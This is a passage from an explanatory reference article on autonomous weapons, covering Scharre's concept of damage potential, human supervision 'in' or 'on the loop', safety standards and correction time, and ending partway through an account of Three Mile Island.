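# The damage potential of autonomous weapons and the human ability to intervene

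## Autonomous weapons and the three ways people supervise them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces have used defensive systems of this kind for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and rockets, and Russia and Ukraine have begun to try autonomous attack drones. Much of the writing about these weapons concerns law and morality, such as whether a machine may take a life and who answers for it afterwards. Safety is also a concern, because any weapon can go wrong, and one whose individual attacks nobody approves could keep doing harm until somebody stops it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2016) called the amount of harm it would do before then the weapon's damage potential. He based the idea on several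 terms for how people supervise machines and how machines fail. Other writers use some of these terms differently, so they need to be defined first.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Scharre had earlier written *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) with the political scientist Michael Horowitz. They found that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: how a person and a machine share control, how complex the machine is, and which task the machine has taken over. A toaster and a land mine both run on a simple switch, and nobody supervises either once it is on, but the land mine is more dangerous because of its task.

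A weapon is considered autonomous if it selects and engages (attacks) targets by itself. A missile can navigate by itself, avoid defences and recognise a tank by its outline, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person decided which tank it should hit.

An autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence (AI). Russia and China have a sea mine, the PMK-2, that reacts to a passing ship by opening a capsule and releasing a torpedo, which then homes in on a nearby vessel. Because nobody picks the vessel, Scharre and Horowitz count the mine among the rare existing weapons with no person supervising the choice of target. Conversely, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not automatically count a weapon as autonomous just because it uses AI for navigation or for analysing intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

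Official definitions now mostly follow the same line. The US Department of Defense has used one since 2012, in its Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. The ICRC's version is nearly identical, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* adds the ICRC's gloss on it: the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. (A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, so the American wording may have changed.)

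In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz wrote that there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. In early September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report that contains one. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a news report in Greek, summarizes the definition as one or more weapons that can act together to identify, select and strike a target without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts this text among the report's positive elements but complains that Russia and the United States weakened much of the rest. The agreement may not go deep. The European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, subtitled its *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) "Consensus Without Agreement?"

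The word "select" is the hardest part of all these definitions to interpret. Some critics argue that any homing missile selects its target, because a sensor in its nose picks something out and steers towards it. Scharre and Horowitz reply that on this reading autonomous weapons are as old as the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones to follow the noise of a ship's propeller. That reply is partly an appeal to convenience, since an old weapon could still be autonomous. Their better argument is that the user makes a different kind of decision when launching a weapon to search for ships nobody has found yet than a submarine captain made when he fired the Zaunkönig at a ship he had already found.

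### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Scharre distinguishes three ways a person can supervise a machine, each with a nickname that refers to the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting.

In semi-autonomous operation, with the human "in the loop", the weapon needs a person's approval before each attack. The American HARM missile, which homes in on the signals of enemy radars, is a current example. Nobody can steer it after launch, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes and detects little to either side, so the pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar to avoid wasting it. The pilot therefore chooses a particular target for each launch and can decline to fire again if a missile hits the wrong thing.

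In supervised autonomous operation, the human is "on the loop", meaning that the weapon attacks by itself unless a person stops it. The American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have modes that work this way. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such defensive systems or were developing them in 2015. These systems exist because a crew that had to approve every shot against a volley of missiles would be too slow to survive it. The crew is on the same ship or base as the system, so it can see what the system is attacking and shut it down, if necessary by physically reaching the hardware, though it may not manage this before the first wrong shot.

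When a weapon operates fully autonomously, with the human "out of the loop", no person can observe and correct it in time. The Israeli Harpy hunts radars, as the HARM does, but with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, it can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. Its operators know the area and the class of target but not which radar it will dive into, and they may be unable to call it back.

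The HARM and the Harpy could carry the same sensor and targeting software. They differ in how long and how widely they can search, which determines how much the user has to know before launching them. This seems to be the clearest way to distinguish a homing missile from an autonomous weapon, and it requires no theory of machine intelligence.

The term "autonomous weapons" covers supervised and fully autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones. These labels describe the relationship between people and a machine at a given time, so a device's label can change. Scharre's example is a household thermostat, which runs fully autonomously while its owner is out, but under supervision if the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone. Outlook India cautions that the three "loop" terms are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the degree of control depends on design, deployment and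 whether an operator can intervene before an attack.

### Failure, misuse and unintended engagements

Scharre says an autonomous system fails when it stops behaving as its operator intends, even if nothing has broken. He cites eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. He also lists faulty parts, coding errors, operators who misread an opaque system, and enemies who feed it false data as causes of failure.

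Failure is judged by the operator's intention, so deliberate misuse does not count as failure. A commander who sends a working weapon against a crowded market has committed a crime, but the weapon has done what he intended. Hacking does count, because a weapon that an intruder has taken over no longer does what its operator intends, even if it does exactly what the intruder wants.

When a failing weapon attacks something, the result is usually an "unintended engagement". Scharre takes this term from the US directive, which defines it as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a weapon can hit the right target and still cause an unintended engagement. A failing weapon can also disrupt an operation without firing at anyone if it ignores commands, and Scharre compares it to a guard dog that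 no longer obeys.

He names three main results of unintended engagements: civilian casualties, attacks on friendly forces (fratricide, in military language) and unwanted escalation. Unlike the other two, escalation can happen even when the targeting software makes no mistake. For example, a military might send an armed, fully autonomous drone to patrol a tense border, where it finds and destroys an enemy radar. The software identified the radar correctly, but no one had decided to start shooting, and in a crisis the other side may not believe that.

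### Predicting and correcting

Often nobody is watching an autonomous system in real time, so Scharre divides effective control over it into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave where it will be used, including the conditions under which it will fail, and so use it only where it will work. The operator must also be able to correct the system when it doesn't behave as intended.

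How much operators rely on prediction and how much on correction varies with the weapon. A Patriot crew can rely partly on correction, because it can halt the system after a bad shot. A Harpy crew has to rely almost entirely on prediction, across a wide area and more than two hours of flight. A HARM pilot's prediction is much easier, because it covers only which radars will be in front of the missile during the next few minutes.

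Autonomous systems become harder to predict as they grow more complex, but Scharre rejects the common claim that complex ones are simply unpredictable. They may behave well under nearly all conditions, but because nobody can test every condition, operators cannot be sure which ones will make them fail. He cites estimates that ordinary commercial software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, which would contain about 2,000 errors even at the lowest of those rates.

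Correction is limited because people often learn of a failure only after the first harm. A supervisor therefore cannot be counted on to prevent a wrong attack, but can keep it from being repeated many times. Scharre's case for keeping people involved rests largely on this ability.

Scharre limits his argument to safety and leaves aside law and morality, including the dispute over "meaningful human control", the contested standard for how far people must understand, direct and answer for a weapon's use of force. He compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones rather than judging them in isolation. He also assumes a weapon that can do its job lawfully under most conditions. He concedes that this is contestable, and offers a narrow set of cases where he thinks it already held in 2016, such as attacks on military vehicles or undersea operations with no civilians present. The assumption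 favors the weapons, because if a particular model regularly mistakes civilians for soldiers, the dangers Scharre describes add to the harm it does when working normally.

### Weapons that select targets in late 2026

In 2016, Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist and that no country had said it intended to build fully autonomous ones. The war in Ukraine has made the first statement out of date, though it is difficult to establish by how much.

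The usual arrangement there is still semi-autonomous. An operator finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone through the last seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions, but estimates that they are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed.

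Russia appears to have gone further with a drone called the V2U, which has been in combat use since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and examples from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. These findings are good evidence of what the drone can do, but they do not establish who or what chose the target in any given attack.

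The best-documented case is the attack of 6 July 2026 on Zaporizhzhia, which The New York Times investigated. Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station, with no radio link back to the operators. One drone struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say its software was probably targeting propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

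Salon describes the same strike as a more limited form of autonomy, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on what counts as the target. If the station was the target, a person selected it, and the drone resembles a homing missile. The drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if the station was only the area to search, because nobody selected the tanks.

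The evidence comes from one side of the war. Ukrainian officials say they read the drone's navigation images and targeting code from its unencrypted computer. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The code can reveal which objects the software would attack, but the claim that the software had locked on to a propane tank in the final seconds is still an inference.

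Ukraine's own record is even less certain. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the newspaper that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in 2026, and that Ukrainian quadcopters in autonomous mode had killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024. The second claim rests on his word, but if it is true, those deaths came two years before Zaporizhzhia. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report by UNN, thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons and expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

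In November 2026 the Turkish outlet A News reported that public information still did not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. Hindustan Times says this is unlikely to change soon because a drone whose operator marked the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that found its own target, and investigators may have only the wreckage to tell them apart.

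## What damage potential is and how to calculate it

Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a failing system could do before its operator is able to correct it. The drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia destroyed itself on impact, so it could not attack anything else. A reusable aircraft with several missiles and faulty targeting software has a higher damage potential, because after its first mistake it could fly on and fire at the next object that the software took for a target.

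Damage potential refers to the harm that could happen, so a weapon can have a high damage potential and never hurt anybody by mistake. This harm has an upper limit, because even a system that nobody can reach eventually stops when it finishes its task or, if it is a weapon, runs out of ammunition or fuel.

### The five factors

Scharre makes damage potential depend on five things: inherent hazard, correction time, speed of attack, magazine depth and geographic reach.

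Inherent hazard is the harm a machine can cause if it does its task wrongly, and it depends on the surroundings as well as the task. A faulty self-driving car, for example, is more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. With weapons, the armament and the type of target matter most. An autonomous weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs has a greater inherent hazard than one that fires a taser. Other things being equal, a weapon that attacks people is more hazardous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars, presumably because a civilian looks more like a soldier than like a tank.

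Correction time runs from the first wrong attack until a person's action stops further ones. It includes any communication delay and the time people need to notice the failure and decide what to do.

The speed of attack determines how much harm a weapon can do in that time. Scharre illustrates this with a self-driving car that has a steering wheel and a brake so that the person inside can take over. If the car is moving slowly and the person is attentive, these controls may not prevent every accident, but they can keep the car from hitting one pedestrian after another. He calls the same controls "merely the illusion of control" when the car is moving at highway speed in dense traffic and the driver is not paying attention. Similarly, a supervised weapon can still have a high damage potential if it attacks much faster than its supervisor can react.

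Magazine depth, the number of attacks a weapon can make before its ammunition runs out, limits the damage it can do even if nobody intervenes. Geographic reach matters because a weapon can attack only what it can get to, and a larger area usually contains more things that it could mistake for targets. Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a quadcopter that has a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage.

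The factors limit one another, so scoring each one separately and adding up the scores would be misleading. Doubling the number of missiles on a drone makes no difference if its supervisor always stops it after the second shot, and a quick supervisor makes little difference with a weapon that has only one shot. Scharre also defines an aggregate damage potential for all the weapons of one type operating at the same time, because every copy of the software may have the same flaw.

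### Consequence and probability

Scharre divides the risk of using an autonomous weapon into the probability that it will fail and the consequence if it does. Damage potential measures only the consequence. The US Department of Defense makes the same division in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which sets out guidelines for minimising both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

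Better testing may make failures rarer without reducing the damage a failing weapon could do, while a smaller magazine reduces that damage without making failures rarer. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he still considers its risk qualitatively different because a single failure could do much more damage.

Scharre also has a practical reason for looking at consequences separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his theory of "normal accidents" that some complex systems, in which one fault can quickly set off others, will have accidents sooner or later, however unlikely each one is. Scharre applies this to modern weapons and adds that designers often cannot accurately predict the rate of such accidents. Consequences take less guesswork because a drone's owner knows how many missiles it carries and how long it can fly,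 even though nobody may know how likely its software is to fail over a particular city.

Damage potential is therefore most useful when the probability of failure is least certain. It is also easiest to misuse then, because it doesn't show whether a frightening worst case is extremely improbable.

### Four weapons with the same targeting error

Scharre's main example compares four anti-radar weapons that could share the same seeker (the sensor that finds the target) and targeting software. The HARM missile and the Harpy, a loitering munition that flies for longer, both exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that would carry several missiles and return to base. One would need a person's approval for each attack, while the other would attack by itself. Suppose the software in all four has the same fault and misidentifies a civilian weather radar as an enemy air-defence radar.

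With the HARM, the fault matters only if the weather radar is in the seeker's narrow view during the missile's short flight. The pilot could also consider beforehand whether the intended radar was in a town or near civilians.

The Harpy searches for hours, so it is much more likely to come across the weather radar, and nobody has considered that particular radar or what is next to it. Each Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so it can destroy only one target. Its operators can stop launching more, but they may be unable to recall the ones already in the air.

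If a unit launches one Harpy every 10 minutes and the first one mistakenly dives into a weather radar after two hours, as many as 11 others could be in the air with the same fault. If the unit fired HARMs at the same interval, each missile would finish its flight before the next launch. A person decides on every launch in both cases, but only the HARM operator learns the result of one launch before deciding on the next.

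The semi-autonomous drone would search as widely as a Harpy. When it found a radar, it would send the target data to a remote operator, perhaps with an image of the object and its surroundings. Scharre says this would need relatively little bandwidth. The operator might recognise the weather radar and refuse to attack. If the operator didn't recognise it, one missile would hit the radar, and the operator could then examine later targets more carefully or halt the mission. This assumes that the operator gets enough information to make an informed decision, and Scharre says that approval as a formality would not count.

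The fully autonomous drone would search the same way but fire without human approval. It could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and depending on its design, it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

| Weapon | Who approves the attack | How long it can search | Wrong attacks by one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The pilot, for a particular radar | About 4.5 minutes | 1 at most |
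| Harpy loitering munition | The operator, for an area | More than 2.5 hours | 1 at most |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A remote operator, for each target | Hours, depending on design | 1 if the operator then halts it |
| Fully autonomous drone | The operator, for an area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons by their nature have a higher damage potential than equivalent semi-autonomous ones. The two drones support this well, because they could be the same aircraft with the same missiles and differ only in the need for approval. Without that need, a drone could repeat a wrong attack until it runs out of missiles, instead of being stopped after the first.

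The two munitions support it less well. Each can make only one wrong attack, and Scharre assumes that their warheads are equally powerful. He ranks the Harpy higher because it searches for longer and over a wider area, which makes it more likely to find a wrong target, but under his own division of risk, that is a difference in probability. There are two better reasons for the ranking. A wider area may contain something worse to hit than anything near the HARM's aim point, such as a radar beside a hospital, and operators may have launched many Harpies before they discover the fault.

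### A formula for damage potential

Scharre offers no equation. The following formula is this reference's own formalisation of his list:

n = min(M, K, 1 + floor(r × t))

D = h × n

D is the damage potential, n is the number of wrong attacks, and h is the harm done by each attack. M is the magazine depth, K is the number of wrong targets within reach, r is the rate of wrong attacks, and t is the correction time. "Floor" rounds down to a whole number, and "min" takes the smallest of the three values in the brackets.

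The formula measures time from the first wrong attack, which is why the third value begins with 1. (Scharre measures it from when the system begins to fail, which may be earlier.) Further attacks follow at regular intervals, and r × t, rounded down, is the number that occur before somebody stops the weapon. The weapon cannot make more attacks than it has ammunition for, or attack more wrong targets than it can reach, so the formula takes the smallest value.

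A hypothetical drone carries eight missiles over an area with plenty of wrong targets. After its software fails, it makes one wrong attack every 10 minutes, so M is 8 and r is 0.1 per minute.

If each attack needs approval and the operator halts the drone after the first mistake, n is 1. If the drone attacks by itself and a supervisor stops it after 25 minutes, r × t is 2.5, which rounds down to 2, and n is 3. If nobody can stop it, t has no limit, so only the magazine limits n, which is 8. The software fault is the same in all three cases, but if each wrong attack kills two people, the damage potential is two, six or sixteen deaths.

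How much a supervisor helps depends on how fast the drone attacks. The next table gives the number of wrong attacks with the same eight missiles at two attack speeds.

| Time until a person stops the drone | One wrong attack every 10 minutes | One wrong attack every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 6 |
| 25 minutes | 3 | 8 |
| 60 minutes | 7 | 8 |
| Never | 8 | 8 |

The drone fires its last missile 70 minutes after its first wrong attack at the slower speed, and 7 minutes after it at the faster speed. In general this time is (M − 1) / r, and a supervisor who takes longer than that to intervene prevents no damage. To stop the drone after a single wrong attack, the supervisor has to act within 1 / r, which is 10 minutes at the slower speed and one minute at the faster. If the supervisor takes 25 minutes to react, the faster drone does as much damage as it would with no supervisor, which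 is an example of what Scharre calls the "illusion of control."

Magazine depth is easy to count, but r is harder to determine because it is the rate of wrong attacks only. A drone that also fires at real targets has fewer missiles left for wrong ones, so its full magazine is only an upper limit on its wrong attacks. The value of t cannot exceed the time the weapon can remain in operation.

K is the hardest value to estimate, because it requires knowing which objects would trigger an undiscovered fault. A cautious planner could assume that wrong targets are plentiful and estimate damage potential from the other two values. That assumption would be reasonable over a city, but it would exaggerate the danger of a weapon hunting submarines in empty ocean.

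Treating h as a constant is also a simplification, because a wrong attack on a bus full of passengers does far more harm than one on a parked truck. When targets differ this much, D should be the sum of the harm done by each attack, and the worst case is the sum for the n most harmful attacks within reach. The Harpy's greater reach would then raise its damage potential even though n stays at 1.

Escalation does not fit the formula, because the first wrong attack may start a war and seven more may make little difference. In a crisis, requiring a person to approve the attack beforehand helps, but someone who can only stop the drone afterwards may be too late. Scharre's argument that people limit the damage by intervening is therefore stronger for civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces than for escalation.

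### How safety engineers grade the chance to intervene

Safety engineers were grading people's ability to intervene before Scharre wrote about weapons. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard that American military programmes follow (MIL-STD-882E), defines risk much as he does, as a combination of how severe an accident would be and how probable it is.

Under the standard, engineers cannot rely on those two quantities alone for software and must consider how severe an accident could be together with how much control the software has over the hardware. The standard says that the probability of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and that historical data cannot supply it. Software usually serves one particular application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for a mechanical part.

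The standard sorts software control into five categories. "Autonomous" software controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention to prevent an accident. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and intervene. This category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately. "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, and several independent safeguards exist for each hazard. "Influential" software produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident. The fifth category is software with no effect on safety.

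These names can confuse readers of Scharre. The standard's semi-autonomous category is closest to his supervised operation, in which the machine continues unless something stops it. A weapon that waits for a person's approval is closer to the redundant category, but an approval button alone would not qualify it, because that category also requires independent safeguards.

Engineers use the category and the severity to decide how thoroughly to examine the software. If an accident could kill someone, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both need the most demanding examination, which includes analysing the requirements, architecture, design and code and running in-depth safety tests. Redundant software needs the same work except the code analysis. A programme that skips the most demanding work must record the software's contribution to the risk as high, and its manager must decide whether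 to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

Another common practice is even closer to the idea of damage potential. Engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident, and give each failure a probability. According to conference slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), they conservatively set the probability of a software failure to 1 if they have no analysis to support a lower figure. They thus assume that the software will fail and work out what happens next. A calculation of damage potential begins with the same assumption.

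The standard cannot replace damage potential because its worst severity category, "catastrophic", begins at one death or a loss of $10 million. The hypothetical drone is catastrophic whether it kills two people or sixteen, so the scale does not reflect the benefit of a supervisor who stops it after the third attack. The scale is suitable for deciding how much checking software needs, but choosing between one missile and eight requires a scale that distinguishes between higher levels of damage.

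The standard's ranking of remedies does apply to autonomous weapons. Eliminating the hazard through design comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding safety devices, providing warnings and, last, relying on procedures and training. Under the standard, engineers should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for hazards that could kill or seriously injure people. This favours a smaller magazine or a smaller area over relying on a well-trained supervisor to keep t short.

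The 2012 text is no longer the latest. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a version dated 27 September 2023 as current. Another set of NDIA slides links an update that month to a Pentagon plan for protecting civilians, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to include objectives for reducing civilian harm.

Carmakers grade the chance to intervene differently. Under ISO 26262, their standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard on three factors. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, and exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely the driver, or somebody else in danger, is to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Together these ratings determine how rigorous the safety work must be, from ordinary quality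 management up to a level called ASIL D. The ratings involve enough judgement that the engineering association SAE issued separate guidance on them in 2015, as EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* explains.

Controllability and correction time both depend on what a person can do once a machine has failed, but they affect different parts of the calculation. In ISO 26262, exposure and controllability together represent how probable the harm is, so a driver who can react in time makes an accident less likely. In Scharre's account, people often notice the failure only after the first wrong attack, so their intervention makes the accident smaller. The difference arises because a car usually stops after it crashes, so preventing the crash is what matters, whereas a drone with eight missiles can make eight wrong attacks.

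Automation causes the same difficulty for vehicles and weapons. If nobody is driving, engineers cannot count on a driver to react, just as a military cannot count on a supervisor who has no contact with the weapon. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) calls the lack of a convincing safety concept a main obstacle to automated vehicles, and says the issue becomes more important as the level of automation rises.

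The part of ISO 26262 that covers hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles*, dates from December 2018 in its current edition. ISO is preparing a new edition of the standard and has sent its members a draft of the part on software. Work on a new version of the hazard-analysis part began in October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body.

Some engineers want to use the two standards together. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how to apply the car standard in military programmes, because the military standard gives little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk. This could improve the software in an autonomous weapon and make failures rarer, but it would not produce an estimate of how many wrong attacks the weapon could make.

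### What damage potential leaves out

Damage potential assumes that a weapon has failed, so it cannot show by itself which of two weapons is safer. The hypothetical drone can make up to eight wrong attacks without supervision, but only one if an operator approves each attack and stops the drone after a mistake. If both versions fail equally often, the unsupervised one does up to eight times as much harm on average. But if the unsupervised version fails less than one-eighth as often, it does less harm on average, even if it makes all eight wrong attacks every time it fails.

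Nobody can tell which of these applies without failure rates, and Scharre gives none. A large advantage in reliability is conceivable for a simple task in a simple environment, but a military would need to do a lot of testing to demonstrate it. The timing of failures also matters, as well as the average. Eight wrong attacks in one night could destroy a friendly unit, while eight spread over several years would each be a tragedy but would give the operators time to find the fault.

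Damage potential in Scharre's sense also excludes harm from a weapon that works as intended. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) give the example of a drone that recognises faces, which one user could use to attack a terrorist and a dictator could use to terrorise citizens. The dictator's drone may have a tiny damage potential in this sense, because it carries a single small charge and rarely fails to do what its operator wants.

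They also point out that a military's use of AI to support decisions could greatly increase civilian deaths even if people remain in charge. In such a case, a weapon that needs approval for each attack would be rated as having low damage potential, even if its operators were approving attacks on targets from a badly compiled list.

Conn and colleagues prefer to assess each autonomous capability rather than the weapon as a whole, because designers can add such capabilities to almost any weapon. They propose a public database that would describe each capability's uses, programming techniques and known risks. It would also hold more detailed records for individual weapons, including how their capabilities interact. These records would reveal dangers that a count of missiles misses. For example, a navigation system can make faulty face recognition more harmful by bringing the weapon within reach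 of more people. But because the descriptions are in words, they would not show how much worse that fault becomes when a drone carries eight missiles instead of one, so the two approaches are more useful together than either is alone.

Finally, damage potential does not include the losses from leaving a weapon unused, or from using it only with a person's approval. For example, it does not count people who die because a crew approved its shots too slowly. Scharre acknowledges that autonomous weapons could react faster to attacks. When an enemy jams communications, they could also let uncrewed aircraft defend themselves or strike targets that appear unexpectedly.

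A broader checklist can take this into account. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the research organisation CNA, lists 565 questions in 13 groups for militaries to consider before they hand decisions to a machine. One group concerns whether a mission's length and area could invalidate earlier risk assessments, and another concerns the loss of command and control, so they overlap with Scharre's geographic reach and correction time. Another group covers necessity, meaning whether autonomy brings a military advantage in proportion to the added risk. The study counts a lower probability of collateral damage as part of that advantage.

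Whether a weapon needs to act without human approval depends on the situation, even for weapons with the same damage potential. On a ship under missile attack, requiring approval could lead to more deaths than a malfunction would. If a drone is patrolling a quiet border, waiting for approval might delay it by only a few minutes.

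## The time between a failure and its correction

In the formula for damage potential, correction time is a single number, t, but in practice it consists of five delays. Somebody has to notice that the weapon is doing something wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do and send a command, and the command then has to take effect. Scharre names some of these delays but does not treat them as separate steps. Separating them is useful because they have different causes. A faster radio link, for example, does not help a supervisor notice the problem sooner.

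### The five steps

People can be slow to notice a failure because a weapon may not detect its own mistakes. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has no sensors that could establish whether an aircraft it has just shot down was friendly, so its crew has to find out some other way. According to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, automation is especially likely to surprise people when it acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback. All three conditions, according to the paper, will probably apply to operators of autonomous weapons.

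Operators can take much longer to understand a failure than to notice it. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots identified the loss of the airspeed readings within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread what it was doing, put it into a stall, and discovered their error too late to save the 228 people on board. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, physical cues that the remote supervisor of a weapon would not have. They and the ground controllers still needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings.

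Deciding whether to stop a weapon takes longer when stopping it is also dangerous. If a ship's crew shuts down its defences after one bad shot, the next incoming missile may hit the ship. The crew can save time by agreeing beforehand on when to stop, but it will then sometimes switch off a system that was working.

Sending the command takes almost no time on a ship or base with a wired connection. A remote supervisor depends on a radio link, which may be slow. A commander may also choose to do without the link, and UNIDIR gives the example of one who values radio silence, perhaps to surprise the enemy, above an operator's ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down. If the link fails altogether, t lasts until the weapon stops by itself.

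Finally, the command has to take effect. An order to cease fire does not stop a missile that has already been launched, unless the missile can receive commands in flight. Scharre notes that even when a person can take over, as in an airliner, they may have to steer the machine back to a safe state.

All five steps can be quick under good conditions. On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a guided weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer announced that he was ditching the weapon, and he steered it into an empty field. He needed about nine seconds to notice, understand and decide, and he prevented even the first wrong attack. However, he was watching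 one weapon on live video with his hands already on the controls, and he only had to recognise a church, not diagnose a software fault.

### When intervention comes too late

Whether a delay matters depends on how soon the weapon would run out of ammunition anyway. The last of its M attacks comes M − 1 intervals after the first, at (M − 1)/r, so a stop prevents something only if the five delays together are shorter than that:

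t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ < (M − 1) / r

The supervisor then prevents M − 1 − floor(r × t) wrong attacks, where t is the sum of the delays.

The drone with eight missiles uses them up in 70 minutes if it makes one wrong attack every 10 minutes, but in only 70 seconds if it makes one every 10 seconds. Suppose its supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice the failure, 25 to understand it and 10 to decide what to do, and the command takes 2 seconds to arrive and 3 to take effect. The total is 55 seconds. A confusing display that adds 15 seconds to the time needed to understand the failure would raise the total to 70 seconds.

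| Time between wrong attacks | Time until the last missile | Wrong attacks if t is 55 seconds | Wrong attacks if t is 70 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 70 seconds | 6 | 8 |
| 1 second | 7 seconds | 8 | 8 |

If the drone attacks once every 10 minutes, the confusing display makes no difference. At one attack every 10 seconds, the display keeps the supervisor from preventing the two attacks that could still have been stopped. At one attack every second, the drone has no munitions left after 7 seconds, and even someone as quick as the F-15E's weapons officer would be too late.

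A rapid-fire gun can leave as little time to intervene. Suppose one fires 10 rounds a second from a supply of 500, and let r count rounds instead of targets, because a gun usually fires many rounds at each target. The gun fires its last round after 49.9 seconds, so the supervisor who needs 55 seconds to stop it can't prevent any of the shots. If the supervisor needs only 5 seconds, the gun still fires 51 rounds.

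A long time limit does not make a weapon safe. If the drone carried 16 missiles instead of eight and fired one every 10 seconds, the limit would rise from 70 seconds to 150, because the drone would take longer to fire them all. It would still make six wrong attacks before the supervisor who needs 55 seconds could stop it. If nobody intervened, it would make 16 wrong attacks instead of eight.

### Three Mile Island and Knight Capital

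Industrial and financial accidents give some idea of how long the steps take when a system is complicated. On 28 March 1979, a leaky seal at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps came on, but a valve that somebody had left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it was closed. The reactor shut itself down, but the hot core kept raising the pressure. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

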